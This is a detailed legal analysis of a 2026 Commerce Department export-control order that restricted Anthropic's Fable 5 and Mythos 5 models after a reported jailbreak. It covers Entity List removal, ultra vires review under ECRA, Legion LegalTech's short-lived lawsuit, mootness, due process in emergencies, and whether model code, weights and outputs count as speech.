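### How foreign companies get off the Entity List

The Entity List is BIS's public list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send specified items without a license. A listed company has a more clearly defined way to petition for relief than Anthropic had. By rule, BIS made explicit a listed party's right to request removal and set out a procedure for doing so (Federal Register, 2008).

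The party writes to the chair of the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. The chair must send the request to every member, and the members vote within 30 days of receiving it unless they all agree to postpone. The party then gets a written decision. BIS says the committee also reviews the whole list every year, and Supplement No. 5 requires it to consider whether the grounds for each listing still apply.

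The committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. If a removal vote fails, a department that supports removal can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where a majority is enough. The listed company cannot do this, and it has no appeal under Part 756.

Anthropic might have done worse under the Entity List procedure. A single objection from the Pentagon would have defeated its petition at the first stage, and even a successful petition could have taken longer than 18 days. But the procedure does offer an identifiable group of decision-makers, a deadline for their vote and a regular review that does not depend on the company's bargaining power.

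The June letter also had no end date, unlike the emergency orders that BIS uses against suspected violators. BIS's *Penalties* explains that the bureau can issue a temporary denial order, which usually suspends all of a company's export privileges, without hearing the company first. Such an order lasts at most 180 days unless BIS renews it.

### Why Anthropic complied and negotiated

A company can also ask the Secretary to withdraw his letter. The request needs no special form and has no deadline, and he need not reply. The review is not independent, because the Secretary issued the order himself, but he can lift the order the same day.

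Anthropic took this route. Reuters reported that Lutnick held regular calls with the company and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined the meeting at Commerce on June 15. When Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26, he wrote "I have determined" that the safeguards were appropriate, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied and did not sue. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that after Legion went to court, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. Why Anthropic chose this course is largely a matter of inference, but it had strong reasons.

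The penalties made it dangerous to keep serving foreign users while disputing the order. Under the U.S. Code, a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can separately impose a civil fine, which it listed as up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS had counted each foreign account as one violation, 10,000 accounts would have exposed Anthropic to about $3.7 billion in fines. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars other businesses from taking part in any transaction with it that is subject to the EAR. For a developer with customers and suppliers around the world, that could be worse than the fines.

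Talking was also faster than applying for a license. Lutnick lifted the order on day 18, when an application filed on June 12 would still have been with the reviewing departments. Rozenshtein observed on June 15 that both sides had signaled they wanted a quick resolution, and that the government wanted one because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. That concern gave Anthropic some leverage, which a smaller developer might lack.

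Anthropic had other business with the government to consider. It had filed to go public at a time when its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon was moving to find other AI suppliers. A second lawsuit could have hardened the administration's position when Anthropic needed its cooperation. But Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's designation in court and later asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider a ruling against it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, so fear of suing the government does not fully explain why it responded differently to the export order. A likelier explanation is that the designation left its ordinary commercial products on sale during the case, whereas the export order had made two of them unavailable to everyone.

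Negotiation required concessions from Anthropic. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, though Axios noted that he did not elaborate. The talks also set no rule that another developer could rely on. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he sued because he thought the order set a dangerous precedent, and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

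## Can a court review an export control order?

A federal court can stop an export control order, but only on narrow grounds. People who challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set an order aside if the agency misread its statute, ignored important evidence or failed to explain its decision. Congress has exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from that kind of review, so Anthropic or a customer would have had to show something worse than an ordinary legal mistake.

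### What § 4821 removes

The exemption in 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) frees "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from most of the APA, including the sections on public comment, formal hearings and judicial review. BIS could therefore send Anthropic a binding letter without breaking the APA's notice rules, and Anthropic could not use the APA to sue over it. Congress had written nearly the same exemption into an earlier export control statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix*. The exemption does not extend to the Freedom of Information Act, so a customer could still have requested the unpublished letter, although export control law has its own confidentiality rules.

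The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has held that § 4821(a) blocks suits under the APA but not every suit. A challenger can still claim that an order plainly exceeded the statute (an ultra vires claim) or violated the Constitution. A company can also defy the order and defend itself when the government tries to punish it.

FedEx paid $500,000 to settle BIS accusations that it had committed 53 violations by helping to send aircraft parts and other equipment to France and Pakistan without licenses. It then sued on both constitutional and ultra vires grounds, arguing that Commerce could not penalize a carrier that did not know it was helping with an unlawful export. The district court rejected the constitutional claim on the merits, which suggests that § 4821 leaves such claims open. On appeal, FedEx pursued only the ultra vires claim and lost in *Federal Express Corporation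 v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022).

That ruling makes it risky to defy an order. If Anthropic had kept serving foreign users because it sincerely believed the order was invalid, and a court later disagreed, that belief would not have protected it from civil fines. It might have helped in a criminal case, where the government must prove a willful violation. BIS could also have pursued a cloud company that helped deliver the model without knowing about the order.

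The U.S. Code guarantees a formal hearing before any civil fine, and the company could argue there that answering a prompt is not an export. But the Commerce Secretary appoints or designates the administrative law judge who presides. The exception that restores the APA's hearing rules for fines does not restore its rules on judicial review, so it is unclear how closely a court would check the result.

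### The ultra vires test

The leading export control case began with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In July 2020 Commerce put the mill's operator, Changji Esquel Textile, on the Entity List for using forced labor, which the company denies. Changji sued a year later and asked for a preliminary, or provisional, injunction against the listing. The district court refused, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. As Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, set out the test, a challenger must show that:

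- Congress has not expressly barred review;
- there is no other procedure for reviewing the statutory claim;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

In FedEx's case, the government no longer disputed that ECRA allows some judicial review and provides no other procedure for it. A challenge to an export order therefore depends on showing that officials violated a clear prohibition.

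Changji argued that ECRA barred the Secretary from listing a company for human rights abuses. The Act tells the Secretary to list foreign parties under a policy concerned with weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure, and it mentions human rights in a different part. The court answered that nothing in the Act forbade such a listing, and that another clause lets the Secretary take any other action needed to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits it.

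Changji also complained that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The court doubted that breaking a regulation could ever make an action ultra vires. In any case, it would not examine whether the facts supported the listing.

These rulings would weaken most of the arguments against Lutnick's order. The claim that remote access is not an export may well be right, but judges would probably treat it as an ordinary dispute over what a word in the statute means. The complaint that the military-intelligence regulation allows controls only on "specific exports" concerns a regulation rather than the statute. The pending Remote Access Security Act would not help much either. When Changji pointed to a bill that would have added human rights to the listing criteria, Katsas replied that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command.

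A challenger has a stronger argument that the government never identified an emerging technology, because § 4817 makes identification a condition of the power Lutnick cited. But the government could respond that the section does not forbid sending a letter before identification. The protection for "informational materials" comes closest to meeting the test, because Congress wrote it as a prohibition. A court would still have to accept that an AI model or its answers are informational materials, which nobody has established. The prohibition also limits only § 4817, so the government could still defend the order under the military-intelligence rule.

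Millett cites an earlier D.C. Circuit decision that an agency in an ultra vires case must defend its action on the grounds it gave at the time. Under that rule, Commerce could not easily have switched to a theory missing from the June 12 letter, such as the idea that Fable 5's individual answers were controlled technology.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that there is little room for ultra vires claims. Texas and a local business, Fasken, had challenged a federal license for a private nuclear waste storage site, although neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding. Six justices borrowed the D.C. Circuit's description of an ultra vires claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game, and said the challengers had tried to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim". Farah (2025) reports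 in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts thought the decision might restrict such claims well beyond nuclear licensing.

In that decision, the justices kept ultra vires review strict a year after the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron*, the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Ultra vires review was already stricter for challengers than *Chevron*, though Changji's lawyers might have hoped for a friendlier hearing once *Chevron* ended in 2024.

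### What Legion claimed

Legion, the legal software company with developers in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. The defendants included Lutnick, and Anthropic was not a party.

Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company argued that it was losing ground it could not regain because "the pace of frontier AI advancement is blistering".

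Legion's complaint alleged that the order exceeded ECRA and violated the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind economic sanctions. Lutnick had not invoked IEEPA, so Legion was probably relying on that Act's protection for informational materials. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion also argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that every leading model could review code for flaws.

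The APA claim seems hard to reconcile with § 4821. Legion could have argued that an order outside ECRA is not a function "exercised under" ECRA, so the exemption does not apply. FedEx had made the same argument in a footnote, but Millett dismissed it as the ultra vires claim in another form and also ruled that FedEx had raised it too briefly to preserve it.

Legion asked the court to vacate (cancel) the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). On July 7, Sawicki (2026) reported for Law360 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order. No judge had ruled on them.

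### Can a customer sue over an order sent to a developer?

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means it must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling is likely to remedy. Anthropic plainly had standing, since Lutnick had addressed the order to the company and threatened it with penalties.

Legion's injury was also concrete, because it had lost a tool it was entitled to use. The government's best objection would have been that it did not cause the injury, since Lutnick had not ordered Legion to do anything and Anthropic had chosen to disconnect everyone, including Americans. Legion anticipated this by alleging in its complaint that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), holding that a plaintiff can sue over harm that the government causes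 by coercing someone else.

Legion would probably have had standing on that basis, at least for its Canadian developers, because Anthropic could not lawfully serve them without a license, whether or not it kept serving Americans. A customer with only American staff would have had to prove that Anthropic had no practical way to separate it from foreign users. That was a strong argument on June 12, but it would have weakened once Anthropic could check nationality.

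Legion would also have had to show that a court order would help. It had not sued Anthropic, so the judge could not have ordered the company to restore Fable 5. But Anthropic had publicly opposed the shutdown and wanted its customers back, so it would very likely have restored access if it felt safe from penalties.

*NRC v. Texas* is a weaker obstacle here than it might seem. The challengers lost partly because the Hobbs Act, which governs court review of certain agencies' orders, allows only a party to the nuclear licensing proceeding to seek review. ECRA has no such rule, and BIS held no proceeding that Legion could have joined.

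A customer is still a less useful plaintiff than the developer. Legion could argue that the order exceeded the statute, but it could not easily have complained that officials denied Anthropic a fair hearing, because courts generally do not let one party assert another's rights. Legion also knew much less than Anthropic about the jailbreak and the talks with the government.

### The case ended in two weeks

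| Day | Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | June 12 | Lutnick issues the order |
| 11 | June 23 | Legion sues |
| 14 | June 26 | Lutnick allows approved organizations to use Mythos 5 |
| 18 | June 30 | Lutnick lifts the order |
| 25 | July 7 | Sawicki reports that Legion has dropped its claims |

The court had one week between the complaint and the end of the order. The court's local rules give the government seven days to oppose a request for a preliminary injunction. Even if Legion had filed its request with the complaint, the government's response would have been due no earlier than day 18. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order faster, sometimes within hours, but the plaintiff must still show that it is likely to win.

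Changji's case moved at a more typical speed. The company sued in July 2021 and lost its request for an injunction on November 4, according to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*. The D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in July 2022.

Officials can also narrow a lawsuit by easing an order in stages. Mayer Brown notes that the organizations approved for Mythos 5 on day 14 operate and defend critical infrastructure. If an approved electricity company had sued over Mythos 5, it would have lost most of its reason to continue the suit, while Legion still had no access to Fable 5.

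### Would the case have been moot?

Federal courts must dismiss a case as moot once a ruling would make no practical difference. Legion got what it had asked for when Lutnick lifted the order, so the government would almost certainly have moved to dismiss.

Under the voluntary cessation rule, a defendant, including the government, cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping what it was doing after someone sues. The case continues unless the defendant proves that it cannot reasonably be expected to do the same thing again.

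The Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) shows how much the government must prove to have a lawsuit dismissed as moot after it lifts a restriction. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued over his placement on the No Fly List. The government removed him in 2016 and later declared that it would not relist him based on "currently available information". All nine justices found that inadequate because the government had not ruled out relisting him if he did the same or similar things in the future. The Court called the government's task a "formidable burden" (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*).

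*Fikre* would have given Legion a good answer to a motion to dismiss. Lutnick lifted the controls on two models but, as far as is publicly known, did not give up the power to issue another such letter. Kessler then told Congress that BIS still had tools to limit the spread of models. Anthropic itself expects researchers to keep finding narrow jailbreaks, so the circumstances that led to the order could easily return.

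The government could reply that it had acted on a particular flaw, which Anthropic had since fixed, and that the prospect of another order against a model Legion used was speculative. That reply is stronger against Legion than against Anthropic, because a customer can change suppliers. The justices also stressed that their ruling in *Fikre* was provisional and might change with new facts.

Another exception applies if the plaintiff can show that this kind of action ends too quickly to litigate fully, and that the plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. Eighteen days is clearly too short. But Lutnick's letter had no end date, and a similar letter about chips might stay in force for years. The government could therefore argue that such orders are not inherently short and that this one ended early because the talks succeeded.

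Legion therefore had a reasonable chance of avoiding dismissal for mootness under the voluntary cessation exception, and a poorer chance under the exception for short-lived disputes. But success on either would only have let the case proceed to the ultra vires test. Dropping the case was an understandable choice for a small company whose product was working again.

### Getting relief while the order is in force

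To get a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without one, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Some D.C. Circuit decisions let a strong showing on one point make up for a weaker one on another. In Changji's case, the court left open whether that approach is still valid, but found that Changji had not raised even the "serious legal question" that the approach requires at a minimum.

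Legion might have met that lower standard, because the question of remote access is new and BIS's past advice supports Legion's side. It is much more doubtful that Legion could show it would probably win.

Legion's claim of irreparable harm was also mixed. Courts usually don't consider lost money irreparable harm unless the loss threatens the survival of the business, which may explain why Legion called the harm "existential". But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, as TechSpot pointed out, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Legion had operated without Fable 5 until June 9. Its better argument was that rivals who did not depend on Claude could move ahead while its own engineers were idle.

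On the public interest, the government would have relied on national security. Millett describes judicial deference as applying "with full force" to export controls, and Katsas treats it as an extra difficulty on top of the ultra vires test. But deference has limits. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California rejected the Pentagon's security case against Anthropic, finding no "articulable basis" for believing the company would sabotage its model. In September, however, a divided D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's security grounds in a related case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The judge in Legion's case would have had to follow the D.C. Circuit.

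An injunction might have helped only Legion. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not grant injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. A judge could have barred BIS from penalizing Anthropic for serving Legion while leaving the order in force for everyone else. Legion had asked the court to vacate the whole order, but courts usually grant that remedy under the APA.

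### Evidence the plaintiff cannot see

In an ordinary APA case, the agency would have to give the court the record behind its decision, which here would include the unpublished evidence about the jailbreak. If parts were classified, the agency could ask to show them to the judge alone, and the plaintiff's lawyers would have to argue against material they had never read.

In an ultra vires case, the judge might never look at the evidence. Katsas wrote that this kind of review leaves "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". Legion could have shown that the jailbreak was trivial and still lost, because the court would have asked only whether Lutnick had violated a clear statutory limit. A challenger who wants a court to examine the facts would do better with a constitutional claim.

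Secrecy can also work against the government. The lower court kept Fikre's case alive partly because the official declaration did not disclose what he had done to get on the list, so nobody could tell whether it might happen again. If Commerce had asked the court to dismiss Legion's case as moot, it would have had similar difficulty proving that the danger was over without describing it.

### Can anyone recover money for the lost weeks?

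A company probably could not recover damages from the government. According to Millett, ultra vires review is available only for injunctions, and the APA does not allow damages either. The company could instead claim that the government had taken its property, even temporarily, and owed it compensation under the Fifth Amendment. But Anthropic kept its models throughout, and a court would be unlikely to treat an 18-day limit on selling them as a taking.

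Customers would have an even harder time getting compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War. A buyer with a contract for some of that steel sought compensation, but the Supreme Court refused because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the buyer's contract. Legion, which had a contract for Fable 5, was in much the same position. Whether it could recover anything from Anthropic would depend on the contract's terms.

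The lack of compensation can help a plaintiff argue for an injunction, because some judges accept that a financial loss is irreparable if no later judgment can repay it.

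## How much notice and hearing does the Constitution require in an emergency?

A developer that cannot sue under the APA can still argue that an export order violated the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". A court first asks whether officials took something the Amendment protects, then how much notice and hearing they owed and when. Anthropic's claim would have depended mainly on whether, on June 12, waiting a few days was too dangerous.

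### Did the order take liberty or property?

Companies are persons under the Fifth Amendment, and their property includes business interests. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), an American company with Chinese owners had bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon. Citing national security, the President ordered it to sell them, and the court held that the order had deprived the company of substantial property interests.

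Anthropic could have pointed to its contracts with foreign customers, which it could no longer lawfully perform without a license. The government's best answer would have been *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), in which the Supreme Court told a tea importer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That answer is strong for customers abroad but weaker for foreign nationals in the United States, whose subscriptions are foreign trade only if the deemed export theory is right.

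A company can also claim a liberty interest under the stigma-plus test. It must show that the government damaged its reputation and either took away a legal right or largely shut it out of its business. The test goes back to a Wisconsin case in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to a particular woman.

The D.C. Circuit reached different results under this test for two Chinese manufacturers that the Pentagon had put on its public list of "Chinese military companies". In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, showed a protected interest because the listing hurt its reputation and automatically barred it from certain government contracts, grants and loans. It did not have to name a contract it wanted. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026),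 the drone maker DJI argued only that the stigma had largely shut it out of its business. It lost on this point because it still led the world market.

The June order clearly changed Anthropic's legal position, since the company needed a license that its competitors did not. Stigma is harder to show, because Lutnick's letter was private and described a risk that foreign spies would get the models, but did not accuse the company of wrongdoing. Officials did call Anthropic reckless in the press, and a court might treat those remarks as part of the same action. DJI's theory would not have worked for Anthropic, because the company kept selling its older models. Anthropic probably had a protected interest on one ground or the other, but no court has decided this for an is-informed letter.

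Customers have a weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), nursing home residents wanted a hearing before the government stopped funding care at their home, which would have forced them to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. Legion could have answered that the order directly covered its Canadian developers, but a customer with only American staff would not have had that argument.

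### The Mathews test

If the government has taken a protected interest, courts usually decide how much process it owed by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The U.S. Supreme Court weighed:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much other safeguards would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

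George Eldridge argued that he should have had an evidentiary hearing before losing his disability benefits. The Court disagreed. It accepted that a wrongful cutoff could cause hardship, since a decision after a hearing might take more than a year, but a recipient who won would get all the missed payments. The risk of a mistake was fairly low because the agency relied mostly on doctors' written reports. Holding a hearing before every cutoff would also have been expensive, partly because the agency would have had to keep paying people who turned out not to qualify.

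*Mathews* supports the June order less than the case's outcome suggests. Before stopping anyone's benefits, the agency explained its tentative decision, summarized the evidence, gave access to the file and invited a written answer. Anthropic got none of that in writing. A company also probably cannot recover its losses from an export order, whereas Eldridge could receive back pay if he won. But officials believed that waiting to hear from Anthropic was dangerous, and there was no such danger in Eldridge's case.

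### When officials may act first

The leading case on emergencies is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City health inspectors wanted to destroy poultry they considered rotten, and told the cold storage warehouse holding it to hand it over. The company argued that there was time for a hearing because the poultry would keep for another three months. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the city would have had to guard the food in the meantime, at some expense and perhaps without success. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would win only if a jury found that the food had been unfit.

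Under that arrangement, officials who acted too quickly risked having to pay for their mistake, but those who restrict an AI model by export order face no comparable risk.

The inspectors had also stopped the warehouse's whole business until it gave up the poultry. The Court said this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company had dropped that complaint, so the remark does not bind later courts, but it suggests that an emergency measure should go no further than the danger requires.

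In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Court allowed the government to seize a product before a hearing even though no one claimed it was physically dangerous. Federal officials had seized a vitamin supplement eleven times in about four months without first hearing its distributor, claiming only that its booklet misled buyers. The majority held that Congress could decide that consumers needed quick protection even when the product was harmless. Justice Jackson dissented, pointing out that the trial court had found that there was no emergency and that officials were deliberately trying to damage the business before any trial.

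*Ewing* helps the government, but each of those seizures began a court case in which the distributor was entitled to a full hearing. BIS does not have to go to court after it sends an is-informed letter, so a company that wants a hearing must seek one itself.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) involved something closer to a modern shutdown order. Federal inspectors could close a coal mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public or the environment. The Supreme Court upheld this power even though inspectors had sometimes used it wrongly. Congress had defined the danger fairly specifically, and a mine operator who asked for temporary relief was entitled to an answer within five days.

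A developer that receives an is-informed letter has neither protection. The military-intelligence rule refers only to an "unacceptable risk", and the Under Secretary has no deadline for deciding an appeal or a request to suspend the order. In § 4817, Congress authorized interim letters for emerging technologies in general. The government could argue that Congress had therefore already judged speed to be necessary, but Congress did not decide that a flaw in a model's safeguards is an emergency.

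### How soon must a hearing follow?

Courts have not set a single deadline for the later hearing. The allowed delay depends on what the person is losing and how likely it is that the officials were right.

| Case | What the person lost | Delay | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) | A horse trainer's license for 15 days | No guarantee of a hearing before the 15 days ended | Unconstitutional |
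| *Hodel* (1981) | Operation of a mine | 5 days for a decision on temporary relief | Allowed |
| *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) | A public job | 9 months for a final decision | Not too long in itself |
| *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) | A bank president's position | Up to 90 days from request to decision | Allowed |

New York suspended Barchi after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. State officials could suspend him before a hearing, but he was likely to serve the whole suspension before they had to prove their case. The Court therefore required a hearing "without appreciable delay".

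In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why a bank president could wait longer. The FDIC had suspended James Mallen after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. To judge a delay, the justices considered the harm to the private interest, the government's reason for the delay and the likelihood that the first decision was mistaken. They gave most weight to the indictment, because it meant an independent body had found probable cause. They also thought that a suspended official benefits from a careful decision.

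No independent body comparable to a grand jury checked the evidence against Fable 5. Officials said they had consulted the National Security Agency, but that is another part of the government, and Kessler said no interagency review had taken place. Anthropic therefore had a stronger case for a quick hearing than Mallen did. Its situation was also more like Barchi's in one respect, because the order ended before any formal procedure was likely to produce a decision.

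Lutnick could have argued that the daily talks served as the hearing, since they led him to lift the order. They would have been a better substitute for a hearing if the department had put its reasons and evidence in writing.

### What national security changes

Officials acting for national security can withhold classified evidence from the company, but they usually must disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer it before they make a final decision. The D.C. Circuit developed this rule in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The Secretary of State had designated two Iranian opposition groups as a single foreign terrorist organization without hearing them. The court held that once she had tentatively decided to designate them, she had to tell the groups, show them the unclassified material and accept at least a written answer. She could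 postpone these steps only by showing a "particularized need".

The same court applied the rule to a presidential order in *Ralls*. Ralls could present evidence to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. But it had not seen the unclassified evidence against it, so it could not respond to the government's reasons. Ropes & Gray (2014) put Ralls's losses from the forced sale at about $6 million. The appeals court sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond (Justia, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments*, 2014).

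*Ralls* also bears on whether a claim like Legion's would have been moot. A temporary CFIUS order in that case expired when the President issued his own, but the D.C. Circuit held that the challenge to the CFIUS order was not moot and left the merits to the district court. The court treats agency actions that typically last less than two years as too short-lived to be fully litigated. The June order had no end date, which would still have been an obstacle to relying on that rule.

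The D.C. Circuit decided *Hesai* on August 18, 2026, seven weeks after Lutnick had lifted his order. The Pentagon first listed Hesai in January 2024. While Hesai was suing, the Pentagon withdrew the listing, immediately issued a new one with additional reasons and evidence, and only then gave Hesai the record. The court held that the Secretary of Defense should have disclosed the unclassified material and let the company respond before finalizing the new listing.

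The government argued that companies with advance notice might hide their ties to China by moving assets or concealing who owned them. The judges accepted that such a risk can justify acting before giving notice, as when police seize a yacht that its owner could sail away. But the Secretary had not explained how notice would have helped Hesai hide such ties. Hesai's shares traded publicly, and the company already knew that the Pentagon was interested in it.

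The government also argued that Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. The court refused to make Hesai prove that the outcome would have changed, because the company had never had a chance to answer the new reasons. So Lutnick could not have defended the June order just by saying that Anthropic would never have persuaded him.

Hesai won but stayed on the list. As in NCRI, the judges sent the matter back without canceling the listing to the Secretary, who had already relisted the company in June 2026. If a court had treated Anthropic the same way, the company would have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it while Fable 5 stayed off.

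A court might not apply *Hesai* the same way to a dangerous product. The Pentagon's list restricts contracts and funding, and a few weeks' delay in adding a company rarely causes immediate harm. The government would compare a jailbroken model to the poultry in Chicago, but it would still have to explain why the particular case was urgent. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the judge applied *Mathews* and *Hesai* to the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic and found no urgency that excused the lack of notice.

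### Are code, weights and answers speech?

A developer would have a stronger claim to quick court review if an emergency order restricted speech. The First Amendment protects some computer code, but it is unclear how far that protection extends to AI models.

The best-known cases concern encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government told him he needed an export license. A district court agreed with him that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. They also read the Ninth Circuit as denying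 protection to object code, but the panel expressly left that question open.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court added that the government may still regulate what code does if it has a substantial reason. The decision is still good law in the circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

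Model weights are a harder case than source code, which programmers can read, because nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but argues that any licensing system for weights should include speech protections anyway.

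The June order mostly stopped people from getting answers, so the status of the weights might not have mattered much. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a language model, as they protect other writing, without giving the model rights of its own. Courts have not settled the matter. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech. American users could also claim a right to receive information, but Lutnick had not barred Anthropic from serving them.

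### What a license for speech requires

A government that makes people get permission before they speak must follow strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the law allows the ban. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and have a fixed limit, and the court must decide promptly.

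The export rules would fail this test because an exporter has to ask for permission, BIS does not have to go to court, and Congress has removed ordinary judicial review. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* made similar criticisms in 1999, objecting to the officials' wide discretion, the lack of a deadline once a case reached the President or went to internal appeal, and the lack of meaningful court review. Much of that procedure is the same today.

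The government would have a good argument that *Freedman* does not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a licensing system that does not depend on the content of speech needs clear standards but not all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. Lutnick was concerned about what the models could do to computer systems, not about opinions they might express. Anthropic could have replied that the order blocked every answer, including essays and political arguments, to prevent a small number of dangerous ones.

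Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for AI models even if the First Amendment applies, because the system's procedures would protect developers. That reasoning supports a carefully designed licensing law better than it supports an overnight order with no deadline.

### Informational materials

Congress has separately protected the exchange of information with people in countries under sanctions. IEEPA, the sanctions statute that Legion cited, bars the President from directly or indirectly restricting trade in "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films, photographs and news feeds. This rule, known as the Berman Amendment, also limits § 4817.

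Judges have applied the exemption for informational materials to online services. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because its users exchange such materials. A chatbot's answer, usually text or code, looks similar. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, both Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify.

But the Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, limits the exemption to materials that already exist when the transaction takes place. Fable 5 writes an answer only after somebody asks for it, so most answers would fall outside the exemption if a court followed Treasury's reading. The law also makes exceptions for some items that the government controlled for national security under an older export statute, and it is unclear how those exceptions work under ECRA. Given these doubts, a court probably would not have found the prohibition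 clear enough for Legion's ultra vires claim.

### The June 12 order under each side's facts

Assuming Anthropic had a protected interest, the result of the *Mathews* test for Fable 5 depends on whose account of the jailbreak a court accepts.

| | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Anthropic loses its newest products, probably without compensation | The same |
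| Risk of a mistake | Moderate: officials had Amazon's research and had consulted the NSA | High: officials misunderstood a narrow flaw that the company could have explained |
| Government's interest in acting first | Very strong: hostile users could soon get powerful hacking tools | Weak: users could do the same things with other public models |
| Notice and hearing before the order | A brief call may be enough | Written reasons, the unclassified evidence and a day or more to answer |
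| Hearing after the order | Required promptly | Required promptly if any restriction remains |

The outcome depends on how much more harm people could have done with the bypass during the few days a hearing would have taken. That harm largely determines the government's interest in acting before a hearing, and the private interest is the same in both accounts. The risk of a mistake also matters, but courts accept a higher risk when a delay could be disastrous.

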